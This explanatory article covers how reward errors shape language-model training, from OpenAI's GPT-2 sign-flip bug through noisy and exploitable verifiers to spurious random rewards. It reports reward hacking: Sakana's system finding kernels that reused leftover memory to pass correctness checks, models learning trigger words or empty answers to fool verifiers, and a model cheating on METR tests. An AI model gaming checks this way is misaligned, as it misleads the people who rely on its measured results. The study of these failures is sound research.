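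The method worked well when the code was correct. After training using 5,000 comparisons, the model wrote continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). For example, when a passage ended with three visitors approaching a police constable, the trained model made him smile at them.

OpenAI also instructed the labellers to treat anything sexually explicit as strongly negative and never choose it, even if it was cheerful.

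### The penalty for drifting

A policy can raise its score without writing anything sensible. The reward model learned from ordinary text, so its scores may be unreliable for text unlike anything the labellers saw. Ziegler and colleagues showed this using a program that had learned to recognise positive Amazon reviews. When they trained a policy on this program's score alone, the policy answered different passages with the same string of words, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The program rated such output 99.97% positive.

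To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The full reward for a continuation y of a passage x is

R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the policy assigns to the continuation, and ρ is the probability the original model assigned to it. β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a continuation more likely, the logarithm is positive and the reward falls.

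The average of this logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty is usually called the KL penalty. For the cheerful continuations, the researchers adjusted β to keep the divergence near 10. A typical continuation was then about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as before, which averages to a factor of only about 1.5 for each of its 24 tokens.

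The KL penalty is older than large language models. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* traces it to dialogue programs from 2017 and gives the standard reward for language models as a score minus this penalty.

With both parts in place, the policy that earns the most reward gives each continuation a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Training starts from the original model's probabilities and shifts them towards continuations with high scores. Gibberish stays rare because the original model almost never wrote it.

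### The night of the bug

The bug came from a refactor, a reorganisation of code that is not supposed to change what the program does. The error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. According to Ziegler and colleagues, flipping the reward alone would normally have led to gibberish. Instead, the policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it had to continue.

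The researchers were asleep while the program ran and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that a safeguard like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, would have let any labeller stop the training.

That suggestion makes most sense if labellers were reading the output during the run. Some of OpenAI's experiments worked this way, collecting new judgements throughout training to update the reward model. The paper does not specify whether this run was one of them. If it was, the labellers' disapproval probably made the problem worse. Their judgements would have trained the reward model to identify explicit text more reliably and score it lower, and the flipped sign would have turned those low scores into high rewards.

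### Why the text stayed fluent

Ziegler and colleagues describe the bug in words and do not give the faulty formula, so the algebra here is a reconstruction. Suppose the bug negated the whole reward. Training would then try to maximise

−R = −r + β log(π/ρ).

The first term rewards text that the labellers would dislike. The second has become a bonus for moving away from the original model, which makes incoherent text profitable. Now flip the sign of the penalty once more:

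−r − β log(π/ρ).

The penalty again works as intended, and only the score is reversed. The best policy under this formula gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × exp(−r/β), so it favours low-scoring text that the original model could plausibly have written.

This reading explains why the paper says a flipped reward would produce incoherent text. If "the reward" meant only the score r, flipping it alone would have left the penalty in place to keep the text fluent.

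To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a passage has only four possible continuations and β is 0.5. The last three columns show how often the policy that earns the most reward would produce each one.

| Continuation | Score r | Original model | Correct reward | Whole reward negated | Penalty also flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | +1 | 30% | 76% | 0% | 1% |
| Neutral | 0 | 69% | 24% | 0% | 14% |
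| Sexually explicit | −3 | 1% | Less than 0.001% | 0% | 85% |
| Gibberish | −1 | One in a trillion | Almost never | 100% | Almost never |

With the whole reward negated, a policy that always writes the gibberish earns 1 + 0.5 × ln(10¹²), or about 14.8. A policy that always writes the explicit text earns about 5.3, because the original model was much more likely to write that text. Real training moves towards the best policy gradually and may not reach it, so the table shows what each formula favours, not what a given run would produce.

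The second sign error therefore cancelled part of the first and made the text fluent again. The fluent text was harder to dismiss than gibberish would have been, and more offensive.

### Losing ability and reversing aim

The bug reversed the goal of GPT-2's training but, unlike many bugs, did little damage to its ability to write English. The reward the faulty program calculated would have risen during training, as it does in a successful run, while the model became steadily worse at its intended purpose. A researcher watching only that number would have had no reason to worry, but the reward model's original score, recorded separately, would have fallen.

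OpenAI called the output "maximally bad", but it was so only by the labellers' standards. Reversing "positive and happy" alone might have produced gloomy stories. The policy wrote explicit text because the instructions included a rule, meant to keep the model inoffensive, that singled out such text as strongly negative.

A later experiment reversed a reward on purpose and tested what knowledge the model retained. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), Zhou, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer medical questions. A second language model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria worth positive or negative points. In one rubric, for a patient who vomits whenever they try to eat, an answer earns nine points for recognising that being unable to keep down food or drink requires emergency care. It loses eight for failing to acknowledge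 that several causes are possible.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers negated the points for every criterion in the training rubrics. For the vomiting patient, a response would then lose nine points for the emergency advice and gain eight for false certainty. They tested the trained model on 500 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, using correct rubrics, and on two multiple-choice medical exams, MedQA and MedMCQA. These are the results for ordinary reinforcement learning with rubrics, averaged over three runs.

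| Training rubrics | HealthBench | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.4 | 61.8 | 56.3 |
| Correct | 52.0 | 62.3 | 56.3 |
| Half the criteria removed | 43.2 | 61.9 | 56.2 |
| All points negated | 4.3 | 61.2 | 55.8 |

Negating the rubric points cut the model's HealthBench score for useful answers to almost zero but hardly changed its exam results. The model apparently kept its medical knowledge but stopped using it to help the person asking. However, training with the correct rubrics hardly changed the exam results either, so the exams are not very sensitive to this kind of training. A low HealthBench score also doesn't prove that the model gave dangerous advice, because an empty answer would earn few points too.

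Removing half the criteria still left the model far better than before training. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also distinguish incomplete rubrics, which weaken the training signal, from negated ones, which reverse it. They report that the score fell from 23.4 to 2.9 with negated rubrics. However, the results table in Zhou and colleagues' conference paper gives scores with negated rubrics of 4.3 for the ordinary method and 8.2 for their own method, which also shows the model parts of the rubric during training. The survey may have used an earlier version of the paper, but all these figures show a sharp fall.

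### A sorting program with the same mistake

Conventional software can also do the wrong thing competently. Suppose a programmer reverses the comparison in a program that should sort numbers in ascending order. Given 3, 1, 2, it returns 3, 2, 1. If all the numbers are different, every pair ends up in the wrong order because the sorting method itself still works. A random shuffle would put about half the pairs in the right order.

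One difference between the two bugs is how much of the behaviour can be predicted from the faulty line. Anyone who understands the reversed comparison can predict the program's output for every list. Someone who spotted the error in OpenAI's formula could have predicted from the formula alone that the model would write text the labellers disliked, but not that the text would be sexually explicit. The labellers disliked such text because of their instructions, and training on their choices had encoded that preference in the reward model's weights.

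The faults also appear at different times. The sorting program fails on its first ordinary list. OpenAI's policy began as a copy of the original model, so it would have written the same text at first with either sign, and its behaviour changed only as training continued. Correcting the comparison fixes the sorting program immediately, but the policy would need to be trained again, as would any model trained by a faulty program.

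A chess engine is a closer comparison than a sorting program. If its programmer accidentally reversed the sign of every position's score, the engine would use its full search to find bad moves, and searching deeper could make it lose more reliably. People wrote all of the engine's instructions, so this kind of failure does not require learning. It can happen in any system that searches for high scores if the score has the wrong sign.

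### Whether it could matter in a more capable system

OpenAI's incident led people to argue online about a similar mistake in much more powerful AI. They worried that if a system had a detailed description of what people value and could act on it, a flipped sign could make it do far more harm than a system that was merely indifferent to people. The mistake was not purely hypothetical, since someone at a leading AI company had already made it.

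Sceptics replied that such a disaster would require a system with an accurate description of human values and a very effective way of pursuing them, with a mistake only in the sign. If the description were poor, reversing it would not produce the worst possible outcome. Developers also know about sign errors already and can check for them.

A second reply was that the developers would notice in time. A system trained from scratch on a reversed goal would behave badly, or fail to learn anything, long before it could resist being switched off. One participant put the chance of it killing everyone before anybody noticed at less than one in a million. Another, who had started at around one in 3,000, lowered that estimate by about a factor of ten but still considered the risk too high given how terrible the outcome would be. These figures are personal guesses and aren't based on data about how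 often sign errors occur or escape detection.

The other side answered that a capable system might hide the reversal during training, or that developers racing one another might skip the necessary checks. The sceptics thought concealment unlikely because a system would have to learn to deceive people first, and its earlier mistakes would reveal the problem. They conceded that this argument would be weaker if developers added a goal to a system that was already highly capable.

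GPT-2's training was closer to that second case than to training from scratch. GPT-2 could already write fluently before the researchers applied any reward, as newer language models usually can. So a reversed reward can redirect abilities the model already has, but this takes many training steps, which gives people time to look at the output.

A simple test would probably have caught OpenAI's bug before training began. The test would give the reward program one cheerful continuation and one offensive one, with π equal to ρ so that the penalty is zero, and check that the cheerful one gets the higher reward. The reconstructed formula fails this test. It would pass a test of the penalty alone, because making a continuation more likely still lowers its reward.

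Watching the training would also have worked, since the problem was obvious to anyone who read the output. But the researchers were asleep, and the labellers had no way to stop the program. People will notice such an error in time only if somebody checks while the system is still easy to stop.

A partial reversal would be harder to notice than a complete one. If only the emergency-care criterion in the medical rubric had the wrong sign, the model could still learn to give clear, accurate answers to most questions. A reviewer might read dozens of answers before finding one that should have sent a patient to hospital but didn't.

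## Scoring errors that a learner can find and exploit

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write faster programs for graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim that these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch. Within days, outsiders found that some of the programs had been getting credit for work they did not do. The fault was in Sakana's scoring code. It helped only programs that exploited it, and the system had found some of these, whereas OpenAI's flipped sign had affected the score of every output.

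### A speed-up that existed only in the score

Programmers call a program of this kind a kernel, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models translate a PyTorch operation into a kernel and then look for faster versions. A scoring program checked that each kernel gave the same answer as PyTorch and measured how long it took. The system then built on the kernels that scored best. The language models' weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from selection, as in the experiments with random program edits.

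main_horse, a user of the social network X, tested one kernel with an advertised speed-up of about 150 times and found that it was about three times slower than PyTorch. The kernel passed the check if PyTorch ran first and failed if the kernel ran first. It was probably reusing PyTorch's answer. Programs usually leave old data in memory when they have finished with it, so a kernel that allocates memory for its answer may get the memory that still holds PyTorch's. It can then pass the check while doing almost nothing, which makes it look extremely fast.

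Sakana confirmed that its system had found a "memory exploit" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In its statement, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company added that the system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. It thanked main_horse, apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised to revise its paper.

The error raised the recorded speed of these kernels without making the calculation any faster. A customer who installed one would have got a slow program or a wrong answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system raises its measured score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a later study of thousands of attempts by language models to optimise code, treats it as a central weakness of such systems.

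An older example comes from the arcade game Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained neural networks to play the Atari version by making random changes to their weights and moving towards those that scored well. One network finished the first level and then hopped about with no obvious purpose. The game should have moved to the second level, but the cubes began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million. The researchers did not know why. The network did not trigger the bug in most of its other games.

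This was excellent play by the game's own score, and a person trying to set a record might have been delighted to find the trick. But the score was a badly misleading measure of how well the network could play Q*bert as the game's designers intended.

### How random errors weaken the signal

The Q*bert network and Sakana's system could both exploit scoring errors because certain behaviour reliably earned undeserved points. If a verifier makes mistakes at random, a learner has nothing to exploit, and the effect of those mistakes on training is easier to calculate.

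Suppose the verifier is meant to give right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. Let ρ+ be its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and ρ− its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ− on average and a wrong one earns ρ+. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the same result as

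average reward = ρ+ + J × correct reward.

The first term is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the training program subtracts the group's average reward. This leaves the correct signal multiplied by J.

In the earlier example, two of eight attempts at a problem were right. The last two columns show how far the reward for each kind of answer is above or below the group's average.

| Verifier | J | Right answers | Wrong answers |
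|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Flips 40% of rewards | 0.2 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every reward | −1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

If a verifier flips 40% of its verdicts at random, training still favours right answers, but only a fifth as strongly. If it flips half of them, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, so accuracy should not change systematically, although some models' mathematics scores have risen under such random rewards. If it flips all of them, training favours wrong answers as strongly as a correct verifier would favour right ones. The sign error in OpenAI's 2019 run had this effect.

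These are averages over many attempts. In any single batch, wrong answers can by chance receive more reward than right ones, and this is more likely when J is small.

If the errors are random and their rates are known, the training program can correct for them. Cai and colleagues replace each reward r with (r − ρ+)/J, where ρ+ is the fraction of wrong answers marked right and J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If 40% of right answers and 40% of wrong answers are misscored, a reward of 1 becomes 3 and a reward of 0 becomes −2. Right answers then earn 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 on average, and wrong answers earn 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, as they would without scoring errors. However, the correction makes individual rewards vary much more, and it becomes less stable as J approaches zero.

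Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors only slow training down or also change where it ends. Their model describes a common method that divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, then in the simplest case p falls at the rate

η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η depends on the size of the training steps. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction. For any J above zero, p eventually falls towards zero, and errors affect only how long that takes. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1. The last factor is zero when p is 1, because a model that never finds a right answer gives training nothing to reinforce.

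That optimistic result for positive J holds only if training is unlimited and there is no KL penalty, such as the one OpenAI used with GPT-2. With a penalty, training stops moving the model once the reward and the penalty balance. A weaker signal then moves the model less far, and more training does not make up the difference.

### How well the prediction holds

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They flipped rewards at random, trained five models for each combination of error rates and tested them on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of these at the first attempt.

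| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy verifiers would eventually have matched the correct one. The researchers also did not test a full reversal, since their lowest J was −0.1. Even that almost wiped out the model's ability, and did so faster than such a weak signal should have. Rad and colleagues suggest one reason. The model may have written longer answers as it got worse, and the training program gave no reward to answers it cut off.

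The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. For a model that is wrong about 87% of the time, σ is about 0.19 when the verifier rejects 70% of correct programs and 0.44 when it accepts 70% of incorrect ones. The formula therefore predicts that learning starts more than twice as fast in the first case, which fits the result. Rad and colleagues instead cite their formula for late training, but that formula favours the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse.

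The best-known evidence that models tolerate random errors comes from mathematics. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With correct rewards, its score rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. The score still peaked at 72.02% when the researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, but training failed when they reversed them for 50%.

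This experiment does not test J directly. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all four attempts at a question together, so the verifier scored either all four correctly or all four incorrectly. The average J is still 0.2, but the errors within a question are not independent. They also used PPO, which compares each reward with a second network's forecast instead of the group's average.

They flipped whole questions because they thought flipping individual answers would only slow learning. Gupta and Joshi cite a later experiment with the opposite result. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than two points, while flipping only 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

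Lv and colleagues also reported an apparent benefit from errors on two harder tests, where the model's peak score was higher with 20% flips than with none. They attribute this to fluctuations in the scores. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one more right answer raises the score by more than three percentage points.

The tolerance also depends on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. J was 0.4, twice its value in Qwen's successful run, and at that value the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues note that the Llama model was weak at this kind of reasoning even without noise, and they restrict their claim to models that already reason well.

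A further experiment supports the view that training mostly brings out abilities the Qwen model already had. The experiment rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that", without checking its answers. The model's score on MATH-500 rose to a peak of 70.21%, then fell as training on the phrases made them a less useful sign of good reasoning. The model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space, sometimes after it had already found the right answer. A penalty for repeating the same words did not prevent this, because the model reconsidered the problem from a different angle each time.

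### One word that ruined a model

Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested such patterns directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could plant an error in the verifier and still measure the true accuracy. They tested each trained model on 500 new sums, with 16 attempts at each. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo3-7B 16.2%.

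| What the verifier got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected any answer with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

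A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did modest harm, but one that accepted any answer containing the word "python" left both models far worse than before training.

The two words differed in what the models learned to write with them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then usually worked through the sum as before. Soon nearly every answer earned a reward of 1. When every attempt gets the same reward, none is above or below average, so the model stopped improving but kept what it had learned.

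With "python", the models learned to write a short Python program and state its output, which they made up because they couldn't run the program. For the sum above, one model gave −33.054 when the right answer is 79.637. These answers earned full reward, and training replaced a method that was often correct with one that almost never was.

The verifier with the formatting error rejected right answers that contained a particular mark, and the models learned to avoid the mark. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. At first, that included nearly all the right answers, so J was close to zero, and random errors at that rate would have stopped learning. But Qwen started to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated words to its English answers, which made the language detector misidentify their language. Both models then learned arithmetic, though later than usual.

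### Why the rate of an error is a poor guide

The formula for J assumes that the error rates stay the same while the model changes. That is true of random flips, but a policy can learn to trigger an error that depends on what it writes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of a model's answers contain "python" and only 2% of those are right, while 20% of its other answers are right. A verifier that accepts every answer with "python" and judges the rest correctly has a false-positive rate of about 6%. Its J is 0.94, compared with 0.2 for a verifier that flips 40% of rewards. But an answer with "python" always gets a reward of 1, while other answers average 0.2, so training makes "python" more common. Once every answer contains it, the false-positive rate is 100%, J is zero and only 2% of the answers are right.

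Cai and colleagues' correction cannot repair this, because it rescales the rewards but leaves answers containing "python" at the top of the scale. They acknowledge that their formula assumes that errors do not depend on an answer's content.

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" error occur only some of the time. When it occurred half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a correct verifier. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. The Qwen model got worse for about 100 steps and then began to recover.

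Gupta and Joshi explain the result at 50% by saying that answers with the word had too low a "conditional advantage". Egashira and colleagues use this term for how much more often answers with a trigger are right than answers on average, as judged by a correct verifier. This advantage doesn't depend on how often the error fires, so it can't explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that when the error fires half the time, a wrong answer with the word scores about 0.5 on average, so the model scores higher by doing the arithmetic once it is right more than half the time. At 80%, the model has to become much more accurate before that scores higher, and if the error always fires, it never will.

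Conditional advantage helps explain why triggers differ. The researchers made the verifier accept any answer containing a particular three-word phrase and trained a separate OLMo model for each of about 60 phrases. These four show the range of results.

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
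| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases usually accompany sound reasoning, so rewarding them did limited harm. The last two accompany worse answers to about the same degree, but rewarding "Reason step by" ruined the model, while rewarding "Let me verify" did almost no damage. "Reason step by" was more common at the start, so training had more chances to reinforce it, and the model ended up repeating its instructions without answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, and the model apparently learned to do the arithmetic before it learned to rely on the phrase.

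Reducing a verifier's errors can make the trained model less accurate. One of the faulty verifiers accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low. When Egashira and colleagues restricted it to errors on one side, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate. The right answer had been in the middle of the accepted range when the errors went in both directions, but the restricted verifier pushed the models consistently to one side of the right answer.

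A trigger is harmless if the model never produces it. The researchers repeated the "python" experiment with a Qwen model that had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote the word, so it learned as if the verifier were correct. Testing the verifier only with this model would not have revealed the error.

Using a correct verifier at some steps helps. When a model had only stopped improving, using one at every tenth step recovered most of the lost accuracy. Preventing the "python" collapse took a correct verifier at every second step, and even then the models usually learned to trigger the error while also giving right answers.

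### Errors in real verifiers

The planted errors are artificial, but real verifiers make mistakes of both kinds. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a check of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based mathematics verifier, 38.5% of which were right. Tests for computer programs more often accept wrong work. In another check, a search found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

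A learner does not always exploit such a weakness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training a model with programming tests that let some wrong programs through. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the reward recorded during training by 8.37 points but changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 points. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, so the model had apparently not learned to exploit the faulty tests.

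Language models used as verifiers can be much easier to fool. One tended to accept answers that introduced some reasoning but gave none. By the end of training, 94.26% of the answers from the model being trained consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, and most of the answers that the verifier wrongly accepted were empty. Models that learn to exploit tests can also start to behave badly in other situations.

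Some of these studies seem to contradict each other, but both sides can be right because one tests random errors and the other tests exploitable ones. People who flip rewards at random tend to conclude that verifiers need not be very accurate, while people who plant a trigger find that a rare error can destroy a model.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 did not carry over to Llama or OLMo. Some Qwen models may also have already been trained on MATH-500 problems, which would make a poor reward look better than it is. Lv and colleagues' 72.02% is therefore weak evidence about how well other models would perform when trained with noisy rewards.

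Egashira and colleagues avoided contamination by generating new sums, and their main results held with other random starting points and with a model of 32 billion weights. But their OLMo results show that random errors can do more than delay learning. With half of its right answers rejected at random, OLMo reached only about 80% in the 500 steps available, against 93.5% with a correct verifier. Their planted errors were simpler than those of a real verifier, which may have several weaknesses that interact.

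### When nobody can say what the score is

Exploited errors can also make a finished model hard to measure. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some of the tests.

METR estimated the time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours, more than 20 times as long, if it counted as success. Its remaining estimate, 71 hours, probably came from leaving the disputed attempts out. METR did not consider its estimates robust, and it had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

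Only the lowest of the three estimates is within that limit, but it may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating.

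## Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

A verifier that tosses a coin has a J of zero, so training with it should leave a model about as accurate as before, which is roughly what happened in Rad and colleagues' programming experiment. But in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), coin-toss rewards raised a language model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised the same model's score by 29.1 points.

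The researchers made the rewards random on purpose, so this was not a bug. But a broken verifier could give verdicts just as unrelated to the answers, and developers using it might then see their model's test scores go up.

### Five rewards for one model

The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, has about seven billion weights, and Alibaba had trained it specifically for mathematics. Before the reward training, it solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems. Shao and colleagues trained it for 300 steps with each of five rewards and kept the other settings the same.

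| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the box that the prompt asks for | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers also raised scores, which is as puzzling as the gain from coin tosses. The researchers kept only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and they rewarded that answer. A right answer earned nothing, so J was below zero. The formula for random errors predicts that the model should then get worse, but these errors were not random, because the reward depended on what the model wrote. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured mostly sound work. The verifier also had to find an answer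 in the model's output before checking for a match, which favoured answers in the expected format.

Other developers' models gained much less. Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse with the random, wrong-answer and format rewards. Even Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models made clear gains only with the four rewards that were not random. A different group repeated part of the experiment for *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model.

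### What GRPO does with a coin toss

Shao and colleagues trained the models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the common method described earlier that compares the rewards for a group of answers to the same problem. The training program gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the average, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are then +1, −1, −1 and +1. The program makes the tokens of the first and fourth answers more likely and those of the second and third less likely.

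If a coin flip decides each reward, there are 16 equally likely patterns, and each has an opposite. The opposite of the pattern above is 0, 1, 1, 0, which gives advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1. The advantages of the two patterns cancel, as do those of every other pair. When all four rewards are the same, every advantage is zero. The average push on each answer is therefore zero, whether the answer is right or wrong.

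Shao and colleagues point out that when a good model is given random rewards, most of the answers penalised are right, just like most of the answers rewarded. The high share of right answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

They also tried biased coins that gave a reward 70%, 30% or 0.1% of the time. Each group had 16 answers, so with the 0.1% coin, about 98% of groups contained no reward and the model learned nothing from them. In a group with a single reward, the rewarded answer had an advantage of about +3.9 and the other 15 had about −0.26 each. Even this coin eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points, though the speed of learning varied with the bias. When no answer ever earned a reward, the model did not change.

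A model still drifts when the average push is zero, because each training run follows one particular sequence of coin tosses, and the pushes in it won't cancel exactly. The deliberate noise in ordinary training can have the same effect. The model may end up better or worse, but four different coins all led to large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation and something probably gave the drift a direction.

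### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, which GRPO takes from the older method PPO. After the model writes a batch of answers, the program uses them for several updates, eight in this experiment. During these updates, it compares each token's current probability with the probability the token had when the model wrote it. The program stops raising a rewarded token's probability once it has risen by more than 20%, and stops lowering a penalised token's probability once it has fallen by more than 20%.

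These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach. If its probability falls below 0.68, the program ignores further downward pushes but still applies upward ones. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, above which the program applies only downward pushes. Clipping therefore makes the average push nonzero, which helps preserve what the model already tends to write and makes it hard for rare choices to become common.

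Whether this improves a model depends on its habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28% of the time when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half the gain.

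Two further experiments support the idea that code helped. Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but the same opening lowered a Llama model's score by 21.6 points. The researchers also rewarded any answer containing the word "python", which raised the scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models. Egashira and colleagues had ruined their models' arithmetic by rewarding the same word, but the outputs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made up for its code were often right. In one answer, it wrote code to calculate the distance between two points and then gave an output that was correct to 14 decimal places.

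The use of code cannot explain all of the improvement. When the researchers rewarded only answers without the word "python", the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that training also encouraged other useful behavior, such as less repetition.

The evidence that clipping caused the gain is weaker. Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways, and random rewards no longer produced a reliable improvement. But two of the three also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third just removed the clipping rule, and its results varied greatly between runs, some of which reached high scores.

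### Whether strong models simply suffer less

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They calculated an upper limit on how much clipping can contribute to the training signal and concluded that, with random rewards, it is too small to teach the model anything useful. They agree that clipping lowers the model's entropy, which means the model spreads its probability less widely over different answers, but this doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate.

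They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, so the effect may be less specific to Qwen2.5-Math than Shao and colleagues found. They argue that a model that is usually right before this training gives few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards do it less damage and are more likely to improve it.

This better explains why a strong model might survive random rewards than why it should gain from them, because random rewards also penalise many right answers. Oertell and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues also cite, found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. They attribute the reported gains to details of the training method and the tests.

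### Problems the model had seen before

The higher scores may be misleading because of contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* describes checking for this by giving a model the first part of a test problem and seeing whether it can write the rest. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. A Llama model given the same words wrote a different question.

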